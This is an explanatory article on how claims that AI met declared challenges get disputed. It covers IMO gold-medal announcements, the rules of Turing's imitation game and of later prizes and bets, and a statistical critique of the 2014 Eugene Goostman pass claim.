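# Was the challenge met? Disputed verdicts and changing criteria for declared AI challenges

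## What has to be agreed before an AI challenge can be called met?

Since the mid-twentieth century, people have set public challenges for artificial intelligence (AI). They name a task that machines cannot yet do, such as holding a conversation that passes for human, and offer it as a goal for researchers or a test of their progress. Some challenges carry prizes, and people have bet on others. When a company or research group announces that its system has done the task, others often reply that the achievement does not count.

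Much of this argument has been about two challenges. One is the game now called the Turing test, which Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing machinery and intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden witnesses, human or machine, and a machine does well if interrogators take it for a human. Passes were announced in 2014 for a chatbot called Eugene Goostman and in 2025 for OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5.

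The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which pre-university students write full proofs for six problems. The AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems, with 35 out of 42 points according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

### The parts of a challenge

A declared challenge is a task that someone publicly named, on a known date, as a goal or test for AI. The date matters because any later success should be compared with the wording used at the time. A general hope that computers will one day understand people has no date or set wording, so nobody can meet or fail it.

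Besides a task, a declared challenge needs a criterion, which is the result that counts as success, such as a score or a share of judges deceived. It needs conditions, which are the limits under which a system must reach that result, such as the time allowed, the tools, the amount of human help, and whether outsiders can inspect the system. It also needs a judge and some understanding of which systems are eligible, since a developer may want credit for a private model that nobody else can run. The resolution is the decision that the challenge has or has not been met, together with the date given to it.

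The IMO's *Regulations* settle all of this for human contestants. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. They work alone with pens, rulers and compasses, and may not bring books, calculators, computers or communication devices into the room. Each solution earns a whole number of points up to seven, for a maximum total of 42. Markers called coordinators agree on the scores with the leader of the contestant's team. If they cannot agree, the case goes to the head marker for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair.

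No fixed score earns a gold medal. The Jury decides the medals after the marking, awarding gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3. No more than half the contestants can receive a medal unless two thirds of the Jury approve a larger number. About one twelfth of contestants therefore win gold, or about 50 in a field of 600, and the score they need depends on how hard everybody found that year's problems.

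Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) must be under twenty and in full-time schooling. A language model cannot meet the schooling requirement or enter the examination room, so a claim that an AI won gold must refer to an adapted contest, one that keeps some of the students' rules (the problems, perhaps the hours, perhaps the marking) and drops others. The IMO's regulations for students do not specify which rules carry over to machines, so the challenge has to.

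A challenge designed for AI from the start can better define the task, the conditions, the judges and the eligible systems. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) used ten research problems that mathematicians had solved without publishing the solutions, so that no system could have seen the answers. Each entrant was an open-source program that called publicly available models, and it had one attempt per problem with no further interaction. About 30 expert referees marked the proofs double blind. The criterion still leaves a little room for interpretation because the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Anyone who wants to say that a system "solved" a problem still has to decide whether a correct proof with poor credit to earlier work is good enough.

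### How honest observers reach opposite verdicts

Suppose a newspaper offers a prize to the first computer program that solves its Saturday crossword within an hour. Years later, a program fills the grid correctly in forty minutes, looking up eleven of the answers on the web. Two readers, Ana and Ben, watch the whole attempt and agree on these facts.

Ana thinks the program has won, because the newspaper asked for a solved crossword within the hour and got one. Ben thinks it has not, because solving a crossword means working out the answers, and people would call a human who looked them up a cheat. Both are honest and understood what they saw, so a better recording would not settle the disagreement. They disagree because the newspaper never said what help was allowed. The announcement could have prevented this by adding "without internet access", which would have ruled out Ana's view, or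 "by any means", which would have ruled out Ben's. The challenge is disputed because the program has met it on one defensible reading of the rules and not on another.

People who write questions for forecasting contests face the same problem. The guide *‘Operationalizable’ questions* recommends the "Clairvoyance Test" of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if someone who could see the future could give it a definite answer. One example that struggles to pass is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators", because even a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a goal and how to tell one kind from another.

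When a criterion is left open, people can also agree that a challenge was met but disagree about when. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the driverless-taxi firm. Expansion might mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these happen months apart. Even if all three happen, the choice among them can decide a bet with a deadline.

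### Four kinds of dispute

Ana and Ben disagree over how to read the rules. The relevant evidence is the wording of the announcement, anything its author said about it at the time, and the ordinary habits of people who do crosswords. Sometimes an outsider has to settle such a dispute. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and even "restaurant" meant, and the bet needed an arbiter to define the terms.

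A third reader might instead claim that the program's owner secretly typed in two of the answers. Everyone may agree that this would break the rules, so the dispute is over what happened. Logs and recordings can settle it, if they exist. When a developer runs the attempt in private and publishes only the result, outsiders may have nothing to examine, in which case clearer rules would not help them.

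People can dispute who had authority to judge even when nobody doubts the marking. Suppose a colleague of the program's owner checked the grid and the crossword editor never saw it. Even if the colleague made no mistake, the newspaper can reply that only its editor awards the prize. A similar problem arose with the 2026 Olympiad problems. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) reported a perfect score and said that its model's solutions had gone to the IMO's organisers for grading. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported on LinkedIn that four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, had also scored 42 out of 42 when given the problems. Both reports appear in InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news article. Someone who accepts only the organisers'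 marks will count RedNote's result but not the four that Das reported.

The remaining kind of dispute is over whether the test measures what people cared about. Perhaps the newspaper's readers were interested in the prize because they thought a program would need to understand puns to win it, and then a program wins by searching a huge archive of old crosswords. Ben could accept that it won fairly and still feel that the win left open whether a program can understand puns. The Turing test is more prone to this dispute than most challenges, because Turing openly offered the game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too unclear to answer, and a person can grant that a machine has passed and still deny that it thinks.

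Precise wording does not prevent that last problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. One can write this in two lines of Lean that look right and that the computer accepts as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement, though precise, is false and is not the theorem anyone intended.

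One quarrel may involve several of these disputes, and people shift between them. A critic who thinks a test is worthless may argue as if the winner had broken its rules, and a developer who followed the rules may argue as if that proved the test worthwhile. It helps to ask what evidence would change a person's mind. If a log file could, the dispute is about what happened; otherwise it is about something else.

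### Tightening and loosening

Tightening a challenge means making its criterion or one of its conditions harder than it was when declared. The newspaper would be doing this if it had allowed web searches in its announcement and then refused the prize because the program used them. Loosening means making a criterion or condition easier, such as by setting a limit of one hour and then paying out for a solution that took two. People usually complain about tightening as "moving the goalposts". Loosening probably attracts less notice, because the person who relaxes a condition is often the one with a success to announce. Either change can move a challenge on or off a list of those that AI has yet to meet.

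Verdicts are harder to agree on when the original announcement didn't cover the disputed point. If the newspaper declares after the event that web searches were never allowed, Ben takes this as a clarification, while Ana takes it as a new rule. Whether the rule was tightened depends on what the old rule was, so people who argue about moved goalposts are often disagreeing about how to read the original rules. A threshold can also vary without the rules changing. The IMO's medal cut-offs differ from year to year, but the procedure for setting them is established before the contest, so a contestant who misses gold with a score that would have earned it the year before has no grounds for complaint.

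### What AI can do in mathematics in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) notes that he found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is formal and runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

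That verdict came quickly partly because the criteria already existed. Eight days before the release, Xena had published four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities went through them in order. Was the statement the right one? It came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Did the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did. Did it prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared the two statements and found them identical. Was the proof valid? Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They ran on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. Rubinstein separately compiled all 175,187 files and ran a second, independently written checker over the 1,484,729 declarations that the results depend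 on, and neither step found an error.

Lean can check that code proves the statement written in it, but not that this statement is the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 theorems. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 does not state the main theorem of the paper, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community confirmed that the code states the right theorem. These checks cannot show how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, so a challenge that forbade human help would need other evidence that this condition was met.

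The Riemann proof followed other AI results in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and wrote its results out in full in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported. Earlier that month an Anthropic model had finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), this was the last item on a list of 100 theorems that Freek Wiedijk, a researcher in formal proof, had kept as a benchmark for about twenty years. Buzzard, who had been working on a Lean proof of the same theorem by another route, congratulated Anthropic. There was little to dispute, because the list named each theorem and a proof that compiles either exists or does not. In October *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), described AI as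 "remarkably good at proving theorems", with or without Lean, though the post otherwise warned against formalizing everything in a hurry.

RedNote's model got a perfect score at the Olympiad in July 2026, level with the best seven of that year's 666 human contestants, according to figures in InternetUA. AI's ability to do gold-medal work at the Olympiad is no longer in doubt, and sceptics of the 2025 announcements can accept this. People still dispute whether what OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in July 2025 met the challenge as it had been declared and, if it didn't, which later date should be recorded instead.

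## What did Turing ask for, and how have prizes and bets changed it?

The rules of the Turing test are much less settled than those of the Olympiad. People who announce a pass usually quote a time limit and a percentage. Both numbers are in Turing's 1950 paper, but they are part of a forecast several pages after the game, not part of its rules. Whether a machine has passed therefore depends on which part of the paper one takes as the criterion. The people who later put up money for a pass wrote their own rules.

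### The imitation game

Turing first described the game with three people and no machine. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and then has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. If the interrogator asks about hair, the man might answer that his is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. The woman can say that she is the real woman, but the man can type the same thing.

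A machine then takes the man's place. Turing replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would now go wrong as often as when the man played. That rate is a pass mark of a kind, but nobody can give it as a percentage before running the games with men, because it depends on how well men pass for women. A machine that fools interrogators in 30 games out of 100 would fall short if men fool them in 40, but would exceed the mark if men fool them in only 20.

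Turing's text is unclear about whom the machine should imitate. If it takes over the man's role exactly, it has to pass for a woman. But later in the paper Turing gave the other role to a man, which makes little sense if the machine is pretending to be female. In an introduction to the paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted a machine to impersonate a woman. He still counts the man–woman games as part of the scoring, because they supply the error rate that the machine has to match.

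Turing was more definite about some of the conditions. The machine had to be a digital computer. The interrogator could ask about almost any field of human life but could not demand a physical demonstration, so a witness could claim great strength without having to prove it. The machine could also hide its abilities. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, it waits about 30 seconds before answering an addition problem and gives an answer that is off by 100.

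Turing set no time limit for the game and no number of interrogators. He considered the idea of trying the experiment at once, with several interrogators and statistics on how often they were right. He rejected it because he was asking whether any imaginable computer could do well, and testing the computers of 1950 could not settle that.

### Where the 30% rule comes from

In section 6 of the paper, before answering objections, Turing wrote that he believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play very well. After five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would identify the players correctly no more than 70% of the time, so the machine would fool the interrogator in at least 30% of games. The University of Reading relied on this "30% rule" in 2014 when it announced that Eugene Goostman had passed. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) object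 in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that the university mistook a prediction for a scoring rule.

There is a good case that Turing meant the five minutes and the 70% as a forecast, not as rules. In the same sentence he mentioned computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Nobody proposes to disqualify a program for using more memory than that, and if the memory was only part of the forecast, the other two figures presumably were too. Turing also didn't need a second criterion, because he had already asked whether the machine would do as well as the man.

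The 70% figure would be a strange pass mark in any case. Tossing a coin to choose between the two witnesses would give the right answer half the time. Few people would call a machine indistinguishable from a human if interrogators were right 70% of the time, which is more than twice as often as they were wrong.

The other reading has some support, but the experiment Turing expected would have tested his forecast about the progress of computing. When he restated his question, he asked whether a computer could play "satisfactorily", and the 70% is the only number he ever attached to good play. Near the end of the paper, he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment, so he did expect somebody to run games and compare the results with his figure. If a machine had fooled 30% of interrogators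 in 2000, his forecast would have been right, but someone would still have had to compare the machine with the man.

The forecast could also count as a declared challenge, since it has a public date, a threshold and a time limit. The fifty-year limit would then be part of the challenge, so a success in 2014 or 2025 would be more than a decade late.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which reports the GPT-4.5 experiments, instead uses a win rate of 50% as its threshold. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human, so at 50% the interrogator does no better than chance. This threshold is harder to meet than 30%, and at least as hard as matching the man, unless men fool interrogators more than half the time.

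The five-minute limit has lasted longer than the 30% figure. Jones and Bergen kept it for their first two experiments, but allowed 15 minutes in a later third one. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) even lists five minutes among the rules of the imitation game, though Temtsin and colleagues point out that Turing never specified a duration.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran the comparison that most testers skip. They recruited people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and analysed 37 games in which a man imitated a woman and 37 in which OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo imitated a human, all without a time limit. All but one of the 37 interrogators who faced the machine identified it correctly, so its success rate was just under 3%, below both the 30% and 50% thresholds. The experiment tested one older model with a single set of instructions, which among other things told it to answer in formal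 language, so it is weak evidence about what later models can do. But it shows that Turing's original game is practical to run. Including the comparison takes about twice as many games and more than twice as many volunteers, which may be why so few testers do it.

### The 1952 broadcast

Two years after the paper, Turing described a different test on BBC radio. *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952) was a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing proposed a jury of people who were not experts on machines, who would question one hidden witness at a time. A machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of them. Each jury would judge several times and would sometimes face a real man, so that its members could not simply answer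 "machine" every time. The machine could delay its answers or make spelling mistakes to seem more human. Turing dropped the woman from the game and gave no percentage or time limit.

This is a two-party test, in which the interrogator questions one witness at a time. In the 1950 game, a three-party test, the interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side. The change affects what a score means, because a three-party interrogator has to choose one of the two, so guessing gives 50%. A two-party judge can call every witness human if trusting, or a machine if suspicious. Jones and Bergen expect the three-party test to be harder for the machine, partly because the interrogator can compare it with a real person.

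A two-party test can be very hard for machines to pass, however, when the judges are suspicious. At a contest at Dartmouth College in January 2000, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. Rapaport similarly distinguishes "credulous" judges, ordinary people having a friendly chat, from "incredulous" ones, experts who probe for weaknesses. He concludes that there is no single Turing test, only a variety of similar tests.

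Turing also gave a much later date in the broadcast. When Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, Turing agreed, saying "at least 100 years, I should say," which means 2052 at the earliest. The speakers were reading from a prepared script, so the answer was deliberate. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, one of Temtsin's co-authors, cites this reply against what she calls the myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000.

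Even so, "myth" seems too strong. The interrogator in the 1950 game could already ask about almost anything, so allowing any question was hardly a new condition. In a BBC talk in May 1951, Turing also thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was replying. Perhaps he became more cautious over the following eight months, or perhaps in 1952 he was imagining a longer and more searching interrogation than five minutes allows. He didn't explain the difference, so neither date is a reliable deadline for the test as a whole.

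### The Loebner Prize

In 1991 the New York businessman Hugh Loebner started an annual contest for programs that imitate people. Temtsin and colleagues trace how its rules changed. Each year the program that best imitated a human won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, so the contest had a winner even if no program passed the test. A program that passed a two-party test would win a grand prize of $100,000. The jurors ranked the witnesses by how human they seemed, and could talk to each about only one topic, which the witness chose. The topic limit was a large concession to the machines, since Turing had valued the game because the interrogator could bring up almost any subject.

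In 1994 the organisers offered a silver medal and $25,000 to a program that convinced half the jury it was human. They moved the $100,000 prize, now with a gold medal, to a version of the "Total Turing Test", in which the machine must also have a robot body. They did this partly because some chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any real capacity to think, and partly because they believed a machine would need sensory experience of the world to do well.

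The new condition for gold brought back appearance and voice, which Turing had deliberately excluded by keeping the witnesses out of sight. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. A program that could only type was eligible for the $100,000 in 1991, but from 1994 no such program could win it, however well it conversed. The organisers had noticed that programs were improving at the game for what they considered the wrong reasons, and they made the prize harder to win before anybody had won it.

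In 2004 the contest returned to Turing's original three-party format. It last ran in 2019, so GPT-4.5 could not compete for the silver medal. According to Jones and Bergen, none of the many earlier systems built to pass a Turing test had succeeded.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

The most detailed rules for a Turing test come from a bet. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) is a $20,000 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who says no computer will have passed the test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says one will. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The bet was the first on Long Bets, a Long Now Foundation project for public predictions about the distant future.

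Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, wrote that Turing was "very specifically nonspecific" about how to run the test, and set out to be more specific for his bet with Kapor. A committee of three has authority over the details. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, who compete against the computer and must be strangers to the judges. The foils, like the computer, may invent a life history.

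Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A full session has at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews, compared with the five minutes in Turing's forecast.

The computer then has to meet two conditions. First, at least two of the three judges must call it human. Second, each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils. For example, a computer ranked 2, 3 and 3 has a median of 3, so it meets the second condition if the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1. A computer that all three judges called human would still fail if all three ranked it last.

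Even a perfect imitation would not be sure to pass. If the judges could find no difference among the four candidates, their rankings would be more or less random, and the computer would often land near the bottom. Kurzweil did not say how many of the three trials the computer has to pass, so the committee would have to decide. The number matters because passing all three would be far harder than passing one.

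Kurzweil and Kapor can also amend the rules by agreement, but only to fix rules that are inconsistent, unfair or impractical, or to match Turing's "intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine". The last ground could cause trouble, because Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

The computer has to pass in a session held under these rules, so an announcement elsewhere cannot settle the bet. Kurzweil, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session at any time, but Kurzweil or a committee member who calls one before the final session in 2029 has to raise the money for it. In 2014 Kurzweil had a financial reason, at least on behalf of his foundation, to welcome the news about Eugene Goostman. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that he instead found the chatbot lacking, posted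 a transcript of a conversation with it, and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

The wager still appears to be open in December 2026, with three years left and no sign of an official session. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether an AI would pass under the terms of this bet. In October 2025, their combined forecast gave an 85% chance that one would, which strongly favours Kurzweil.

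### The versions compared

The table marks each version as tighter (harder for the machine) or looser (easier) than Turing's 1950 game. A pass mark of a 50% win rate counts as tighter, on the assumption that men imitating women fool interrogators less than half the time.

| Version | Length | Judges | Format | Pass mark | Change from the 1950 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game, 1950 | No limit given | Interrogator of either sex | Three-party | Interrogator wrong as often as when a man imitates a woman | None (starting point) |
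| Turing's forecast, 1950, for about 2000 | 5 minutes | "Average" interrogator | Three-party | Interrogator right at most 70% of the time | Looser on length; looser on the mark if men succeed in over 30% of games, tighter if in fewer |
| BBC broadcast, 1952 | No limit given | Jury of non-experts | Two-party | "Considerable proportion" of the jury fooled | Looser with trusting judges, tighter with suspicious ones |
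| Loebner grand prize, 1991 | Set by organisers | Jury | Two-party, one topic | Passing the two-party test | Looser on questions |
| Loebner silver medal, from 1994 | Set by organisers | Jury | Two-party; three-party from 2004 | Half the jury convinced | Hard to compare before 2004; tighter on the mark afterwards |
| Loebner gold medal, from 1994 | Set by organisers | Jury | Total Turing Test, with a robot body | Passing that test | Tighter |
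| Kurzweil–Kapor wager, 2002 | 2 hours per candidate | Three, chosen by a committee | One computer and three humans, interviewed separately | Two of three judges fooled, and a median rank at least equal to two of the humans' | Tighter on length and mark |
| Temtsin and colleagues, 2025 | No limit | Non-experts | Three-party | Interrogators no more accurate than in man–woman games | None |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | 5 minutes; 15 in a later experiment | Students and online participants | Three-party | Win rate of at least 50% | Looser on length, tighter on the mark |

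## Did Eugene Goostman pass the Turing test in 2014?

Eugene Goostman is a chatbot that plays a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that on 7 June 2014 the chatbot had become the first program to pass the Turing test, by convincing 33% of 30 judges, which would be ten, that it was human. A year later the organisers published the ten conversations with the judges' decisions. Only six of the ten judges had marked Eugene as human, and the other four had marked it "unsure".

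### The event at the Royal Society

Kevin Warwick, then at Coventry University and a visiting professor at Reading, and his colleague Huma Shah ran the tests over two days at the Royal Society in London. The second day was the 60th anniversary of Turing's death. Five programs took part: Eugene, Elbot, JFred, Ultra Hal and Cleverbot. The judges included the actor Robert Llewellyn and Lord Sharkey, who had led the campaign for Turing's posthumous pardon. John Barnden, a professor at the University of Birmingham, was the independent adjudicator.

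*Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes three-party tests lasting five minutes in total, with the two witnesses on separate halves of the judge's screen. Each judge ran five tests, with a different program and a different human each time, so every program took part in 30 tests and every judge met Eugene once. Judges could raise any topic as long as they were courteous. The organisers asked the human witnesses to be themselves and did not pay them.

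The judges knew that each pair consisted of one human and one machine. Turing's interrogator had to say which was which, but the score sheet let these judges mark each witness separately as human, machine or unsure, so a judge could call both human.

Ten judges failed to mark Eugene as a machine, compared with eight for Elbot, six for JFred, four for Ultra Hal and two for Cleverbot.

### What the ten judges decided

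Two of Eugene's ten judges took Eugene for the human and the human for the machine. Four marked both as human. The other four were unsure about Eugene; two of them recognised the human, one was also unsure about the human, and one took the human for a machine.

Eugene's score therefore depends on what counts as a mistake. Six of the 30 judges (20%) called it human. Adding the four unsure judges gives the announced 33%. Three more judges correctly identified Eugene as a machine but were wrong or unsure about the human beside it, and including them would give 43%. Warwick and Shah mention the 43% and prefer 33% as the stricter figure, though 20% is stricter than both.

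The university's announcement had its own rule, that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time. Eugene failed by that rule, because a judge who is unsure has not mistaken a machine for a human. Warwick and Shah rely instead on Turing's phrase "right identification". They count an undecided judge in the machine's favor, because that judge has not made the right identification. That is a fair reading of Turing's sentence, but it does not fit the claim that Eugene convinced a third of the judges.

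It also means that a machine can score by staying silent, as the organisers themselves pointed out. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes a game in which Cleverbot sent nothing, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge typed six messages to it, including "silence is golden", and then gave a verdict of unsure, which counted in Cleverbot's favour. No judge at the event called Cleverbot human, according to *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016). Both of its points must therefore have come from unsure judges, at least one of whom had received no reply. Warwick and Shah accept that a machine could in theory pass by staying silent, and argue from this that a pass does not show human-level intelligence.

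The published decisions also allow a rough estimate of Eugene's win rate if every judge had had to choose between Eugene and the human. In three of the 30 decisions, the judge leaned towards Eugene. In seven, the judge gave both the same mark, and in the other 20, the judge leaned towards the human. Eugene's win rate would have been between 10% and 33%, or about 22% if the seven ties had split evenly.

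### A boy writing in his second language

Vladimir Veselov, Eugene's creator, said in the announcement that the program could claim to know anything, but its persona's age made it reasonable that it didn't know everything. The persona's nationality also helped, since a judge might attribute garbled sentences to poor English and missed references to growing up abroad.

Many critics thought this was cheating, or close to it. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Turing Test 2014* (2014), found the test reasonably well run but thought the character made it easier to pass. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), compared Eugene to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and echoed people's statements back to them. He added that programs in the Loebner Prize contests had long imitated people with built-in excuses.

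Warwick and Shah reply that a machine needs some character to pass as human, and that Eugene did not reveal the basis of its character in most of the ten conversations. The transcripts partly support them. Eugene told one judge that it was 13 and two others that it came from Ukraine, but no judge learned both facts. But judges could make allowances for its English without knowing either fact, and its language seems to have excused more than its age did. Four of the six judges who marked Eugene as human also marked it as a non-native speaker, and two of those four thought it was a teenager. Another of the six took it for an adult native speaker.

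Eugene also changed the subject often. In all ten transcripts it asked where the judge came from or lived, often adding that it had forgotten to ask, and in seven it asked about the judge's work. No judge could notice that these were stock lines, because each met Eugene only once. The judges had time to send only four to nine messages, so a few evasions could use up much of the game. When one judge asked what it was aware of at that moment, Eugene replied that it would rather not talk about it and asked for the judge's profession. The judge, a robotics expert, marked Eugene as human. Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015) credits this habit of steering the conversation, along with occasional grammatical errors, for Eugene's success in fooling judges.

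Turing did not rule out having a program pose as a child or a foreigner, but doing so made the test easier to pass. An interrogator's freedom to raise any subject helps little if the character can plausibly know little about most of them. Researchers met a similar problem in 2025 with persona prompts, which are instructions for a language model to pretend to be a particular kind of person.

### How much ten judges out of 30 can prove

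Turing's forecast was about the chance that an average interrogator would be right. Even if "unsure" counts for the machine, 30 judges give only a rough estimate of that chance. With ten successes in 30, the 95% confidence interval for Eugene's true success rate runs from about 19% to 51%. A program with a true rate of exactly 30% would get past ten or more of 30 judges about 41% of the time. If Eugene had kept scoring 33%, it would have taken more than 700 judges to show, by the usual statistical standard, that its true rate was above 30%.

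Ten was also the smallest number that would do, because nine out of 30 is exactly 30% and the announced threshold was more than 30%. (In a later paper, Warwick and Shah put it at "30 % or more", which nine would have met.) They also argue that a test does not need hundreds of judges, because Turing spoke of a jury. This is a reasonable reading of Turing's 1952 broadcast, but a panel of 30 then shows only how that panel voted, and his forecast was about interrogators in general.

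Eugene had already scored 29% at Bletchley Park in 2012, in a contest with 30 judges, according to Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012). Its score at the 2008 Loebner Prize, held at Reading, is usually given as 25%, but that figure is doubtful. Shah (2009), in *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence*, a post first published three days after the contest, reported that Elbot had deceived three judges and Eugene one. There were 12 judges, according to Discover's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*, so Elbot's score was 25% and Eugene's 8%. Somebody may later have given Elbot's score to Eugene, or the 25% may include judges who were unsure.

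The more events a program enters, the more likely it is to pass at least one by luck. In the table, each event has 30 judges, the program never changes, and it passes if it convinces at least ten judges that it is human.

| True rate of the program | Chance of passing at one event | Chance of passing at least once in three events |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 17% |
| 25% | 20% | 48% |
| 30% | 41% | 80% |

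A program that fooled a quarter of judges on average would therefore have nearly an even chance of at least one "historic" result in three attempts. Each event also included several programs, any of which could have made the news.

The real events were less alike than assumed in the table. Shah, Warwick and colleagues explain in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence* that the 2012 event mixed two-party and three-party tests. Every test in 2014 was three-party, so scores from the two years are not directly comparable. Across all five programs in 2012, judges failed to identify the machine in 7 of 30 two-party tests and 8 of 60 three-party ones. Eugene had also changed. Veselov said that his team had improved the part of the program that manages dialogue, and Warwick and Shah see steady progress by the best machine from 2008 to 2014. They may be right, but the rise from 29% to 33% is little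 more than one judge in 30.

### The other objections

The most common complaint was that the 30% pass mark was only Turing's forecast. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, was among those who made it, and the college's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports his criticisms. The computer scientist Aaronson made the same point in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*. Warwick first answered, in an email quoted by RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?*, that Turing had "clearly stated" the mark. He and Shah later conceded that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction, but argued that it is the only place where Turing gave the test a measurable hurdle.

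The critics are right about Turing's text, but the organisers did not lower the pass mark for Eugene. Shah had quoted the same sentence as the target for the 2008 contest, and *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, which she and Warwick published in 2010, treated 30% as Turing's pass rate. They acknowledged that no program reached it in 2008.

Warwick and Shah's defence of the time limit is weaker. Shanahan thought that Turing would have wanted much longer conversations before anyone spoke of human-level AI. Warwick and Shah answer that five minutes is the only duration Turing mentioned. They also admit that they kept to five minutes because programs could not yet handle more, and that it would be extremely difficult for a machine to fool anyone for 20. Since each judge divided the time between two witnesses, Eugene had to pass as human for about two and a half minutes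 of conversation with each judge.

Shieber also suspected that the judges knew little about chatbots. The organisers reply that Turing wanted a jury of non-experts. But the panel was unusually well qualified. It included a Fellow of the Royal Society and three university professors, who Warwick and Shah concede were not really average interrogators. They also concede that a machine would be unlikely to fool 30% of a jury of 12 computer scientists.

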